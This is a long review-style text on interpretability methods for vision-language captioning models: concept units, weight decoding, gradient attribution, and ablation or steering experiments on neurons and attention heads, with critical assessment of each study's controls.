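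Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues against removing all leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without any leakage will often be inaccurate. Some leakage is benign, on this view, as long as the model still responds correctly when a user changes its concepts. Training can encourage this by penalising errors the model makes after it is given the correct concept values. The argument seems right for captioning, because a caption always contains more than a list of topics.

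### Concept units in text generators

No captioning model of this kind seems to exist yet. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name but reverses the arrangement. A model captions an image, and a classifier then sorts the image using only the caption. This prevents visual information from bypassing the words, but it doesn't explain how the captioner's neurons produced them. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) adds a concept layer to a language model that generates protein sequences rather than sentences. The most relevant evidence comes from text-only models.

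Sun and colleagues also built a text generator, based on Llama 3 8B, with a layer of labelled units for concepts such as "sports news". Because a few concepts can't determine every word, they added a parallel layer of unlabelled units, and both layers feed the output. The decoder in the video captioner can likewise use both labelled and unlabelled neurons.

They trained one version in the ordinary way. For the other, they used a small classifier to identify the concept from the unlabelled layer, and adjusted that layer during training until the classifier failed. To test control, they set one concept's unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated text from the model without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. In the table, "accuracy" is how often the most active unit matched the concept of a given text, and "control" is how often the generated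 text matched the chosen concept.

| Data set (number of concepts) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, concept removed from unlabelled layer | Control, ordinary training | Control, concept removed from unlabelled layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (2) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp (2) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| AG News (4) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DBpedia (14) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

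The labels fit the activations equally well in both versions, but the units' control over the text was very different. On DBpedia, the units of the ordinary version identified the concept 99 percent of the time but steered the text correctly only 21 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues describe this as close to random, which is a slight exaggeration, because chance with 14 concepts is about 7 percent. Still, the researchers could infer very little about a unit's effect on the output from a near-perfect label. Dong and colleagues' training has no step that removes topics from the unlabelled neurons, so their captioner could have the same problem.

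Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, found an even closer parallel to the gap between f and the decoder. Their model writes reviews from a list of numbers that represents four attributes, such as sentiment and cuisine. During training, small classifiers predict each attribute from these numbers, much as f predicts topics. Bing and Shao then found numbers that made the classifiers predict the attributes they wanted, but the generated reviews had those attributes only 41 to 47 percent of the time, about what random guessing would give (42.5 percent).

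The generator could make some use of the numbers. When Bing and Shao instead used a small network to estimate the typical values for the attributes they wanted, 55 to 76 percent of the attributes were right, even for a combination absent from training. The failed search had produced values much further from the training values, at 3.3 to 3.7 on one measure of distance, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for these estimates. A penalty that kept the search closer to the training values raised its accuracy above chance, to 57 percent with GPT-2 and 53 percent with a LLaMA model.

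Tests of the video captioner's neurons should therefore use activations from real clips. If raising the "dog" neuron to ten times its normal maximum fails to produce "dog", the value may be too far outside the range the decoder was trained on. The correction experiment was safer because it used averages from real clips, though adding them to the existing activations could still push a neuron beyond its usual range.

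## Tracing a caption word back to neurons through gradients and weights

The topic labels in Dong and colleagues' video captioner came from a separate predictor that doesn't write the captions. A more direct approach starts from a word the model has generated and estimates how much each neuron contributed to that word's logit. For transformer captioners, researchers estimate this with two calculations, weight decoding and gradient attribution.

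### The two calculations

Both start from a feed-forward neuron's output vector, the fixed list of numbers through which the neuron adds to the model's running state. The vocabulary matrix contains the output weights that turn the final state into logits, with one row for each word or word piece.

Weight decoding applies the vocabulary matrix directly to a neuron's output vector. Suppose vectors have only three numbers, the neuron's output vector is (0.6, 0.1, −0.2), and the matrix's row for "horse" is (0.5, 0.6, −0.2). Multiplying them number by number gives 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, which sum to 0.4, so each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logit of "horse". Repeating this for every row and sorting the results gives a list of the words the neuron promotes most, which can serve as its label. The list comes from the weights alone, so it is the same for every photograph, even one on which the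 neuron is inactive.

Multiplying the weight by the activation gives the neuron's contribution on a particular photograph. With an activation of 3, this neuron adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the logit of "horse". Another neuron with an activation of 8 and a weight of 0.02 adds only 0.16, so the most active neuron isn't always the one that contributes most. Both figures ignore normalization, which rescales the running state and makes each neuron's contribution depend on everything else in it.

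They also ignore any layers between the neuron and the output. Gradient attribution includes those layers by using the gradient, which is how fast the logit changes when the activation changes slightly:

attribution = activation × ∂logit(horse) / ∂activation

If no layers follow the neuron, the gradient is 0.4 and the attribution is again 1.2. If the neuron's effect through later layers lowers the score for "horse" by 0.3 per unit of activation, the gradient is 0.1 and the attribution is 0.3. One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons, whereas ablation needs a new run for each neuron.

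The position where the experimenter measures the activation also matters. A transformer keeps a separate running state for each image patch and each token, and it computes the next word from the state at the last position. A neuron active at that position adds directly to the word's logit. A neuron active on a patch showing the horse's head changes only that patch's state, and it can affect the word only if attention in a later layer carries the information to the last position. This second neuron's direct contribution is zero, so the activation-times-weight calculation doesn't measure its effect on the word, but gradient attribution can.

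### Pictures in a text-only language model

In an early study of this kind, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) combined the two calculations. Their captioner connected BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, through a single linear projection trained on captions. GPT-J's weights stayed frozen. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the largest model discussed earlier. Its 28 layers have 16,384 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in total.

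Schwettmann and colleagues first checked whether the projection already turned patches into words. For 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions and object outlines, they found the five tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary nearest to each converted patch. These tokens scored 19.17 on CLIPScore, which measures how well a text fits an image. Tokens near random vectors scored 19.22, and GPT-J's captions scored 23.62. The researchers concluded that the translation from picture to words happens inside the language model. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the test is crude because a converted patch could carry information about a horse without resembling any single token.

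They then computed the gradient attribution of every neuron on each of the 196 image patches for the first noun in the generated caption. They chose the first noun because the preceding words influence it less than they influence later ones. For each photograph, they took the 100 neurons with the highest scores and decoded each neuron's ten most promoted tokens. They kept a neuron only if at least seven of its tokens were English words of three letters or more. Half of the neurons failed this test, so decoding their weights gave no readable label.

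The remaining labels had some connection with the photographs. In the table, "shuffled neurons" are the same kind of neurons paired with the wrong photographs, and BERTScore measures similarity to the human-written captions.

| Text compared with the photograph | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled neurons | 21.74 | 0.363 |
| High-scoring neurons | 23.43 | 0.385 |
| GPT-J's caption | 23.62 | 0.525 |

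The neurons score close to the captions on CLIPScore, but the researchers took the highest score among each photograph's neurons, whereas each photograph has only one generated caption. Shuffled neurons are a fairer comparison, and the advantage over them is modest.

Some individual labels are convincing. A neuron in layer 14 promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden", and is active on the part of a picture that shows a horse. But Schwettmann and colleagues also list the 20 highest scores for each of seven randomly chosen photographs, and these lists are less convincing. For one photograph, the top five scores all concern the same noun, but the neurons promote words for animals, birds, aircraft, boats and insects. A high attribution score also doesn't make a neuron specific to a particular word. A neuron in layer 9 that promotes "lihood", a programming symbol and "Advertisements"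 appears in the lists for five of the seven photographs. It may help the model produce nouns in general, or its effect may depend on later layers that weight decoding doesn't account for.

The scores also depend heavily on the patch. In the list for a photograph whose top neurons mostly promote words for vehicles, 19 of the 20 entries come from the same patch. All neurons active on a patch share the attention paths from that patch to the word, so one influential patch can raise many scores.

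### Tests of selectivity

Schwettmann and colleagues ran two tests of whether the high-scoring neurons respond to particular objects. In the first, they arranged a neuron's activations on the 196 patches as a 14 × 14 map, enlarged it to the size of the photograph and kept the region above the 95th percentile. They measured how well this region matched COCO's object outlines using intersection over union. In all 12 object categories, the regions for high-scoring neurons matched the object better than those for random neurons from the same layers.

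The size of the overlap is harder to judge. In eight example photographs, the average map of the top neurons scored between 0.13 and 0.68. In the photograph that scored 0.68, the six neurons shown individually scored only 0.32 to 0.53, so the group outlined the object better than any of those six did alone. Low scores don't always mean bad localisation, because a region that covers 5 percent of a picture can't score above 0.17 on an object that fills 30 percent of it, even if the region lies entirely inside the object.

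A neuron could do well on this test and still be active on almost any prominent object. The second test checked for this using ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. For each class, the researchers computed attributions on 200 training photographs and selected the 20 readable neurons that most often ranked in the top 100. On separate validation photographs from all ten classes, each set of neurons had its highest average activation on its own class.

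This is good evidence that the method doesn't just find neurons that are active on every picture. But the test averages over 20 neurons, and photographs differ in more than their main object, so a neuron for water could be most active on a class of boats. Like co-occurrence, the test measures only activations, so it can't show how the neurons affect the caption.

### Removing the highest-scoring neurons

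For evidence about the caption, Schwettmann and colleagues set neurons to zero in order of their attribution and recorded the probability of the original noun. Removing the top 6,400, about 1.4 percent of all neurons, lowered the probability by 80 percent on average. Removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. The *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* shows how the captions of eight photographs changed as more neurons were missing. Three of them are:

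| High-scoring neurons removed | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "a dog with a cat" | "a man surfing on a wave" | "a cake with a message written on it" |
| 50 | "a dog and a cat" | "a man in a kayak on a lake" | Unchanged |
| 100 | "a lion and a zebra" | "a man in a kayak on a lake" | Unchanged |
| 800 | "a tiger and a tiger" | "a man in a kayak" | "a cake" |
| 6,400 | "a tiger" | "a girl in the water" | "the day" |

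Removing 6,400 random neurons left all three captions unchanged. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the examples from Dai and colleagues' recurrent captioner, because it includes a control and an average over the whole COCO validation set. The control is imperfect because the random neurons came from the same layers but weren't matched for activity, and setting a neuron to zero does very little if it was already near zero.

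The captions also show that the ranking is not specific to the noun. In the second photograph, removing the 50 neurons with the highest scores for "man" left "man" in the caption but changed "surfing on a wave" to a kayak on a lake, so these neurons mattered more for other words. In the first photograph, "dog" disappeared after 100 neurons were removed, came back after 200 and disappeared again after 400. The third caption still began with "a cake" after 1,600 neurons were removed.

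The results also don't support the label of any single neuron. The highest attribution in the seven published lists, for one neuron on one patch, is 0.0214. Taken at face value, this means that removing the neuron's activation on that patch would lower the noun's logit by about 0.02 and its odds by about 2 percent. The 20 entries for that photograph add up to about 0.15, so removing all of them would lower the odds by about 14 percent. A neuron can contribute on many patches, so its total could be larger, but the lists show many small contributions.

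### Scoring neurons at the word itself

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, measured activations at the last position instead of on the image patches. Their score, which needs no gradients, is the neuron's activation there multiplied by its decoded weight to the noun. This is the calculation that gave 1.2 for "horse". They justify it by writing the noun's logit as a sum of contributions from the feed-forward neurons, the attention layers and the input, which is exact apart from normalization. But the score leaves out the attention terms and measures only a neuron's direct contribution, not its effect on later layers.

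The researchers studied LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model and InstructBLIP with a 7-billion-parameter one. They asked both models for short descriptions of 1,000 Flickr photographs and scored the neurons for every noun in the captions. They compared the results with those of Schwettmann and colleagues' method, using each neuron's highest attribution on any patch, and with a baseline that picks the neurons with the highest activations at the last position.

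For the noun "church" in a LLaVA caption, the differences are striking. The baseline's top three neurons mostly promote punctuation and name fragments such as "arin". The gradient method's top three promote fragments and, in one case, "bird". Pan and colleagues' top neuron promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", and their second promotes words about religion. To measure this for all nouns, they compared each noun with the ten tokens that each selected neuron promotes most, using three measures of similarity in meaning:

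| Model | Selection method | BERTScore | MoverScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Activation alone | 0.236 | 0.664 | 0.086 |
| LLaVA | Gradient attribution on patches | 0.652 | 0.678 | 0.100 |
| LLaVA | Activation × weight at the word | 0.794 | 0.730 | 0.214 |
| InstructBLIP | Activation alone | 0.626 | 0.656 | 0.071 |
| InstructBLIP | Gradient attribution on patches | 0.339 | 0.663 | 0.089 |
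| InstructBLIP | Activation × weight at the word | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.160 |

This comparison confirms that the most active neurons at a word usually don't promote that word, which matters for anyone who wants to label a neuron from its activations. In the earlier example, the baseline would choose the neuron with an activation of 8 for "horse".

But the test favours Pan and colleagues' method by design. Their score ranks a neuron highly if it has a large weight to "church", and the test checks whether the neuron's largest weights go to words like "church". The baseline doesn't use the weights, so its low scores show that activation and weight are different. They don't show which neurons matter more for the caption, since a neuron can also affect a word through later layers.

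The baseline also differs from counting co-occurrence, because it picks the neurons with the highest activations on one caption, even if their activations are the same on every caption. Co-occurrence counting would label a neuron "church" if it is more active with the word than without it, though that neuron might never be among the most active overall. A closer comparison would select neurons by how well their activations track "church" across many captions, then check both their weights and the effect of removing them.

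### Properties that follow from the formula

Two of Pan and colleagues' other tests have the same difficulty. To test whether a noun has the same neurons in different photographs, they took five photographs with the noun in their captions and counted how many of its top 100 neurons were common to all five. Their method gave shares above 20 percent in LLaVA and mostly above 40 percent in InstructBLIP, while gradient attribution mostly gave less than 10 percent in LLaVA and less than 30 percent in InstructBLIP. Part of this overlap is automatic, because a neuron's weight to a word such as "church" is the same for every photograph and only its activation can vary, whereas the gradient can change with each photograph.

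In a test of specificity, the average score of LLaVA's top neurons was 2.333 for ten related concepts and 0.014 for ten random ones. The related concepts were those that each neuron's weights promote most, and the score multiplies the neuron's activation by the same weights. Any active neuron with uneven weights would show a large gap, so the result is almost no evidence that the neuron responds selectively to something in the picture, such as a church.

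Pan and colleagues' test with shuffled image patches is more informative about the input. They checked how many of a noun's top neurons stayed the same after shuffling. In both models, more neurons stayed the same with their method than with gradient attribution. This suggests that the neurons don't depend strongly on where the object is, although the comparison used only nouns that appeared in the captions both before and after shuffling.

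### Disturbing and rewriting the neurons

If Pan and colleagues' score is right, changing a noun's top-scoring neurons should change the noun in the caption. The researchers added random noise to the output vectors of five neurons at a time and generated a new caption. LLaVA had described one picture as "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". Noise in the top neurons for "sky" removed the sky from the caption, and noise in those for "leaves" removed the leaves. But noise in the top neurons for "tree" or "branches" produced nonsense. The same noise in five random neurons left the caption unchanged.

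The random neurons are a weak control here too. The model multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation, so adding noise to the output vector of a nearly inactive neuron has almost no effect. Five neurons with high activations and small weights to "sky" would be a better comparison, and the activation-only baseline had already identified such neurons. The results are also individual examples, with no success rate.

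In another experiment, the researchers used gradient descent, with a penalty on large changes, to adjust the output vectors of the top five neurons for one noun so that they promoted a different noun. InstructBLIP's caption "a white cat sleeping in a tree" became "a white monkey sleeping in a tree", or the same caption with "clock" or "computer" when they chose those words instead. When they changed "bird" to "horse" in LLaVA using one photograph, the edited model also wrote "horse" for another photograph of a bird, and its caption for a river with no bird stayed the same.

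These edits show that the selected neurons are active when the model is about to write the noun and that their output can determine the word, but not that they determined it before the edit. The neuron with an activation of 8 contributed only 0.16 to the "horse" logit, but raising its weight to "zebra" from 0 to 0.5 would add 4 to the "zebra" logit. Editing this neuron would therefore be an effective way to insert "zebra", even though the neuron explains little about why the model wrote "horse". Editing five equally active neurons with no link to the original noun would show how much the choice of neurons matters.

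### Removing the object first

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, added evidence that the object itself activates the neuron. They studied MiniGPT-4 with a 7-billion-parameter language model, using three COCO photographs for each of 30 kinds of object.

In the first stage, they used inpainting to erase an object, such as a bear, and fill the gap with plausible background. They kept the neurons whose activation on at least one image patch dropped by more than a threshold when the bear was erased. In the second stage, they computed each neuron's activation times gradient for the word "bear" and kept the neurons for which this product exceeded another threshold. The stages cover the two halves of a faithful association, since the first measures how changing the picture affects the neuron and the second estimates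 how the neuron affects the word.

The method works only on photographs where the original caption mentions the object, the caption after inpainting does not, and the editor removes nothing else. The second condition excludes cases where the model writes the word because of the surroundings, so the results may not extend to them. The researchers set both thresholds by hand for each photograph. In one airplane example, the gradient threshold was zero, so the second stage removed only neurons whose estimated effect on "airplane" was not positive.

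To test the neurons, Sato and Takagi added random noise to their activations on all image patches and generated new captions. They repeated this with the same number of neurons from the two earlier methods. In the table, "target removed" is the share of captions that no longer named the object linked to the neurons. "Others removed" is the share of captions for other photographs that no longer named their own object.

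| Method | Target removed | Others removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| Pan and colleagues | 37% | 27% | 11 points |
| Two-stage filtering | 77% | 30% | 47 points |

The difference between the first two columns is the most useful result, because a method can remove "bear" by ruining every caption. Adding noise to the neurons from Schwettmann and colleagues' method turned one bear caption into a long string of the letter R, which counts as a success in the first column. Adding noise to the two-stage neurons changed the bear to "a large, dark-haired man" on the same rocky outcropping. The averages combine words with very different results. At the middle noise level, the two-stage method removed "bed" from 96 percent of captions but "bear" from only 54 percent.

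The comparison with Pan and colleagues is unfair because their score applies to the last position, but Sato and Takagi averaged it over the image patches. Most of the neurons it selected were in the final layer. At an image patch, a final-layer neuron can't affect the caption, because no attention layer remains to carry its output to the position that predicts the word. Noise there has no effect, so the low figure of 37 percent doesn't show that these neurons are unimportant at the last position.

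The comparison with gradient attribution is fairer because that method was designed for image patches. It also comes closest to testing the second stage alone, because both methods use activation times gradient. The large improvement in specificity therefore suggests that comparing pictures with and without the object helps. But the two methods also combine the patches differently, and Sato and Takagi don't report a test with either stage removed, so the first stage may not account for all of the improvement.

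The test also lacks random control neurons, and its noise is extremely strong, with a standard deviation of 40, 80 or 120. The listed thresholds for a meaningful difference in activation ranged from 0.8 to 2.5. Noise that strong could disrupt a word even when added to a neuron that contributes nothing at its usual activation. The results show that disturbing the selected neurons affects their own object more than others, but not that the model depended on the neurons' normal activations to name it. Testing that would require replacing those activations with their values from the inpainted picture.

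### Words with several tokens and groups of neurons

All three studies score one token at a time. When a noun has several tokens, Schwettmann et al. and Pan et al. use the first. For "doughnuts" in LLaVA, the top-ranked neurons would be those that promote the first token, "d", and they might help produce "dog" or "door" just as much. Sato and Takagi's neurons for "pizza" include two that mainly promote the letter "p". These two may help the model begin the word, but calling them pizza neurons would be misleading.

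*Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) links neurons to concepts with fuzzy sets, in which a neuron can belong to a concept to varying degrees. The method isn't limited to single tokens or to the language model's vocabulary, and it treats several neurons as jointly producing a concept. This suits neurons that promote "horses", "ponies" and "ridden" together. Changing activations according to these sets improved the model's answers to questions about images, but that doesn't test how the model chooses caption words. *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Fang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) also develops an attribution method for models that combine text with other kinds of input.

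### When the estimates go wrong

A gradient describes the effect of a slight change in a neuron's activation, but removing the neuron is a large change. Suppose that a later layer passes on at most 1 unit of a neuron's signal to the logit for "horse". At an activation of 3, the signal is already at this limit, so a slight change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The attribution, which is the activation times the gradient, is therefore also zero, even though removing the neuron lowers the logit by 1. Integrated Gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at many points between 0 and the actual activation. Here the average is ⅓, and 3 × ⅓ gives the correct answer of 1. This method requires many passes through the network instead of one.

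Schwettmann and colleagues' version introduces a further error because it uses the neuron's value before its activation function. At a value of 1, GPT-J's activation function returns about 0.84, but the value multiplied by the function's slope is 1.08, so the score overstates the neuron's output by more than a quarter. At −0.75, the function returns −0.17, but its slope is almost zero, so the score is near zero too. Schwettmann and colleagues call the score a rough heuristic, which seems fair.

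Weight decoding has the opposite problem, since it ignores everything after the neuron. A neuron in layer 5 of GPT-J has 23 layers after it, and these can amplify its signal, cancel it or turn it into something else. This is a serious concern for Schwettmann and colleagues' results, because most of their high-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10. In Lee and colleagues' much larger model, accounting for later layers revealed "dog" in the internal state well before direct decoding did. A neuron may therefore contribute to a word even if its decoded tokens are unreadable, and readable tokens don't guarantee that later layers use the neuron that way.

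Both calculations can also give a neuron a high score for "horse" when the neuron raises the logits of rival words just as much. Using the difference between the logits of "horse" and its closest rival would avoid this with almost no extra computation.

Finally, a ranking always has a top neuron, even when no neuron matters much. If 1,000 neurons each add between 0.010 and 0.012 to the logit of "horse", one of them ranks first, but removing it barely changes the logit. Removing a neuron with a high score can also have little effect if a redundant neuron takes its place. To test whether the word depends on a particular neuron, the experimenter has to change that neuron alone and compare the actual change in the logit with the predicted one. The smallest group that Schwettmann and colleagues removed for their published captions had 50 neurons.

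## Switching neurons off or turning them up

An attribution score is a prediction of how changing a neuron would affect a word. Testing that prediction requires changing the neuron, running the captioner again and comparing the results. Dai and colleagues did this in 2018 without control channels, and the random neurons in the tests by Schwettmann, Pan and their colleagues may have been almost inactive already. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have better controls, but they also show new ways that such tests can mislead.

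### Choosing and testing on different pictures

LLaVA 1.5 has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, so on any hundred photographs some will seem important for "dog" by chance. Testing those neurons on the same photographs would seem to confirm their importance. Experimenters should therefore choose neurons using one set of photographs and test them on another.

*From Heads to Neurons* describes experiments of this kind on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers split 12,000 COCO photographs into 7,000 for choosing neurons, 2,000 for adjusting their activations and 3,000 for the final tests. They began with attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer layer that carry information from one position to another. They replaced the output of one head at a time, measured how much worse the captions became, and kept the most important heads, 30 in LLaVA and 25 in Qwen.

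They then computed each feed-forward neuron's contribution to the words of the human-written caption from its activation and output weights, and repeated this with each important head disturbed. A neuron's score for a head is how much its contribution drops when that head is disturbed. A neuron whose contribution falls from 1.2 to 0.5 scores 0.7, while one that contributes 2.0 in both cases scores 0. The final ranking averages these scores over heads and photographs, so it favours neurons that depend on the important heads.

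To test the ranking, the researchers switched off the top 1 percent of neurons, about 3,500 in LLaVA, and captioned the test photographs. The table gives the resulting drop in BLEU-4, which compares runs of up to four words with human-written captions. It also gives the drop for neurons chosen in other ways:

| How the researchers chose the neurons | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, with important heads disturbed | 19.8% | 24.8% |
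| Contribution, with random heads disturbed | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| Contribution, without using heads | 6.2% | 10.5% |
| Highest mean activation | 11.9% | 9.9% |
| Most often active | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Least predictable between active and inactive | 12.2% | 6.2% |
| Random | 2.3% | 3.3% |

The random neurons are a weak control because they came from all layers and were not matched for activity. The neurons with the highest mean activation are a stricter control. Removing them did about half as much damage as removing the top-ranked neurons, which is good evidence that the ranking reflects more than high activity.

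It isn't evidence for any word label, though. The ranking combines all the words of a caption into one target, with more weight on rare words, and it uses activations from the last position of the prompt, before the caption begins. BLEU-4 also falls both when the model names the wrong animal and when it writes a clumsy sentence about the right one.

The choice of test pictures can change which neurons seem important. All 12,000 photographs came from a collection with labelled writing, such as signs and brand names. In LLaVA, removing the neurons that ranked highly for question answering, reading text and captioning lowered caption quality by 14.3 percent. Removing those that ranked highly for question answering and captioning, but not reading, lowered it by 5.0 percent. When the researchers covered the writing, removing the first group lowered quality by 4.4 percent and removing the second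 lowered it by 11.0 percent. Similarly, a neuron might matter for the word "dog" only in photographs where the dog's collar has a name on it.

In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) measured each unit's connectivity by summing the correlations, ignoring signs, between its activation and that of every other unit in the same layer. They computed these correlations across the image patches and text tokens of one input. They then set 1 percent of units to zero, choosing those with the highest connectivity, those with the highest activation, or a random set. Choosing by connectivity lowered accuracy the most in both InternVL3-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

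This test used question answering, and its units were the numbers in a layer's running state rather than feed-forward neurons. He and colleagues also chose the units separately for each input and tested them on that same input, so the result doesn't show that a fixed set would matter on new pictures. Highly connected units tended to recur across inputs, which makes it more likely that a fixed set would matter. But a unit that is highly connected on nearly every input is a poor candidate for a specific label such as "dog".

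### Zero, the mean or a value from another picture

Switching a neuron off means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value can decide the result. Suppose the score for "dog" is 2.2 higher than the score for "cat" on a photograph of a dog. One neuron has an activation of 6 on that photograph, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the lead. The neuron's mean activation over the whole collection is 2, and its activation on a photograph of a cat in the same setting is 1.

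| Value given to the neuron | Lead of "dog" over "cat" | Word |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (unchanged) | 2.2 | "dog" |
| 2 (its mean) | 0.2 | "dog" |
| 1 (from the cat photograph) | −0.3 | "cat" |
| 0 | −0.8 | "cat" |
| −6 (sign inverted) | −3.8 | "cat" |

Setting the neuron to zero removes everything it adds, including the constant amount it adds on every picture. If the neuron is normally never near zero, this may also make the rest of the network fail for reasons unrelated to dogs. Setting the neuron to its mean keeps the constant part and removes only what is specific to this photograph. But the mean can also be an unnatural value, because if the neuron is always either off or at 6, a mean of 2 never occurs in normal use.

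Swapping in the value from the cat photograph is the best way to check a label, because the model really produces that value and the swap tests the difference between a dog and a cat, which the label "dog" implies. A single cat photograph may be unusual, so the experimenter should average the results over many pairs and give the model the same preceding words each time. If zero, the mean and the swapped value give different results, as they do here, the experimenter should report all three.

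"Mean replacement" can refer to different procedures. *From Heads to Neurons* replaced a head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer on the same picture, rather than with zero, because the average pushes the model less far from its normal state. But if the picture shows a dog, the other heads may also carry information about the dog, so this replacement may remove less of that information than a mean over many pictures would.

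### Inverting attention heads

Some of the most specific changes to captions come from attention heads. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B linked to colours, sentiments or quantities. For colours, they took the rows of the vocabulary matrix that correspond to a list of colour words. They then measured how much of the variation in a head's output they could reproduce by combining a limited number of these rows, and ranked the heads by that share.

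Next, they multiplied the output of the top heads by −1 and captioned photographs from Flickr30k. For each of the three groups, inverting 16 heads removed nearly all the words on the list from the captions. CIDEr, which compares captions with human-written ones, always stayed above 80 percent of its original value. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since human captions mention colours and the altered ones no longer do.

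In one example, the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only the word "pink". Inverting the sentiment heads was less precise. It removed a woman's smile from a caption, but also changed "young woman" to "girl" and added hair blowing in the wind.

The controls are better than in most of this literature. Basile and colleagues compared the chosen heads with ten random sets, each with the same number of heads in every layer and none in common with the chosen set. They made an even more useful comparison in Mistral-7B, a text-only model, where they looked for heads that help to produce the names of countries. They also chose heads by a simpler method, the average logit that a head's output gives to country names. Inverting the heads from the simpler method damaged answers about countries and other answers equally. Random controls would not have revealed that these heads weren't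 specific to countries, because the heads did matter to the model's answers.

Inverting a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. If a head adds 1 to the logit of "pink", removing it lowers the logit by 1, while inverting it lowers the logit by 2. Inverting these heads made colour words nearly disappear, but that doesn't show that LLaVA would stop mentioning colours if the heads were removed.

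It also does not support a label for any single neuron, because a head outputs a list of numbers and the information about colour may be spread over all of them.

### Five neurons that could pass for dog neurons

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, asked LLaVA 1.5 to describe pictures of ten kinds of object, including dogs, cats, trains and cups. They ranked neurons by activation size alone on 300 images of each kind, and tested them on 100 new images of each kind. Switching off five neurons destroyed the model's output.

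Removing these five neurons eliminates "dog" from descriptions of new pictures, but it also eliminates "cat", "train" and "cup". Without them, the model fails even when its input contains no picture. An experimenter who ran this test only on dogs could easily conclude that these are dog neurons, because they are highly active on pictures of dogs, removing them eliminates "dog", and removing five random neurons makes almost no difference.

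Two measures help to separate this failure from the loss of a word. Perplexity rises when a model gives low probability to a text, so it is a rough check on whether the model can still produce language. For the dog pictures it rose from 2.2 to about 8,800. CLIPScore could not be calculated because the model produced only the marker that ends a text. (Elsewhere, the paper describes the output from the same intervention as repeated strings of characters.)

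Damage to the image encoder had a different effect. After Lu and colleagues switched off between 17 and 30 percent of its neurons, CLIPScore fell to the level of randomly paired texts and images, but perplexity rose at most about fourfold. They interpret this to mean that the model can still write, but its text no longer reflects the image.

However, perplexity can miss serious damage, so someone has to read the captions. Switching off the language model's neurons one by one lowered CLIPScore from 31 to 21, while perplexity stayed stable even though the captions already contained meaningless strings such as "archivi".

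The number of neurons that must be switched off before a model fails also depends on the model. InstructBLIP failed only after losing between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object. Five is therefore unusually few, but a test of LLaVA that ranks neurons by activation size is likely to include these five.

When switching off or turning up a supposed dog neuron, experimenters should measure how much higher the model scores "dog" than the closest competing words on dog photographs. They should also measure the same gap for "cat" or "bus" on photographs of those things, and the quality of the whole caption. They should repeat the procedure on control neurons in the same layer with similar activity. The five neurons that Lu and colleagues found may have no such controls, which makes the tests on other words even more important.

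### Turning neurons up

Removing a neuron shows what happens without it, while amplifying it shows whether more activity makes the word more likely. The usual way to amplify a neuron is to multiply its activation by 2, but this has no effect when the activation is zero. An experimenter who wants to test whether a dog neuron can put "dog" into the caption of a cat photograph has to set the neuron to a value it takes on dog photographs. Much higher values are risky, as Bing and Shao's review generator showed.

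Basile and colleagues multiplied the output of their chosen heads by 5, a factor they picked to balance more target words against worse captions. With 32 heads, the captions contained over 60 percent more words for colours, sentiments or quantities, and quality fell only slightly. The caption of the dachshund became "A black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater." Together with the effect of inversion, this is good evidence that the heads influence how often such words appear. But the added colour words may be wrong, and counting words from a list can't detect that.

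The results for neurons are less clear. *From Heads to Neurons* doubled the activations of a subset of its top-ranked neurons, and LLaVA's BLEU-4 score hardly changed (0.1290 against 0.1285). It then trained a separate multiplier for each neuron, which could raise or lower the neuron's activation, and the score rose to 0.1407. Multipliers trained for the same number of random neurons gave 0.1260. The chosen neurons therefore offer more control over captions than random ones, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of turning them up.

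The reported significance of this gain is also puzzling. In repeated samples of 500 photographs, the improvement over the unmodified model averaged 1.22 points, with a standard deviation of 0.90, and the paper gives a p-value below 0.001. With that average and spread, nearly one sample in ten should have shown no improvement. The full test set of 3,000 photographs gives a more precise estimate, so the gain may still be real.

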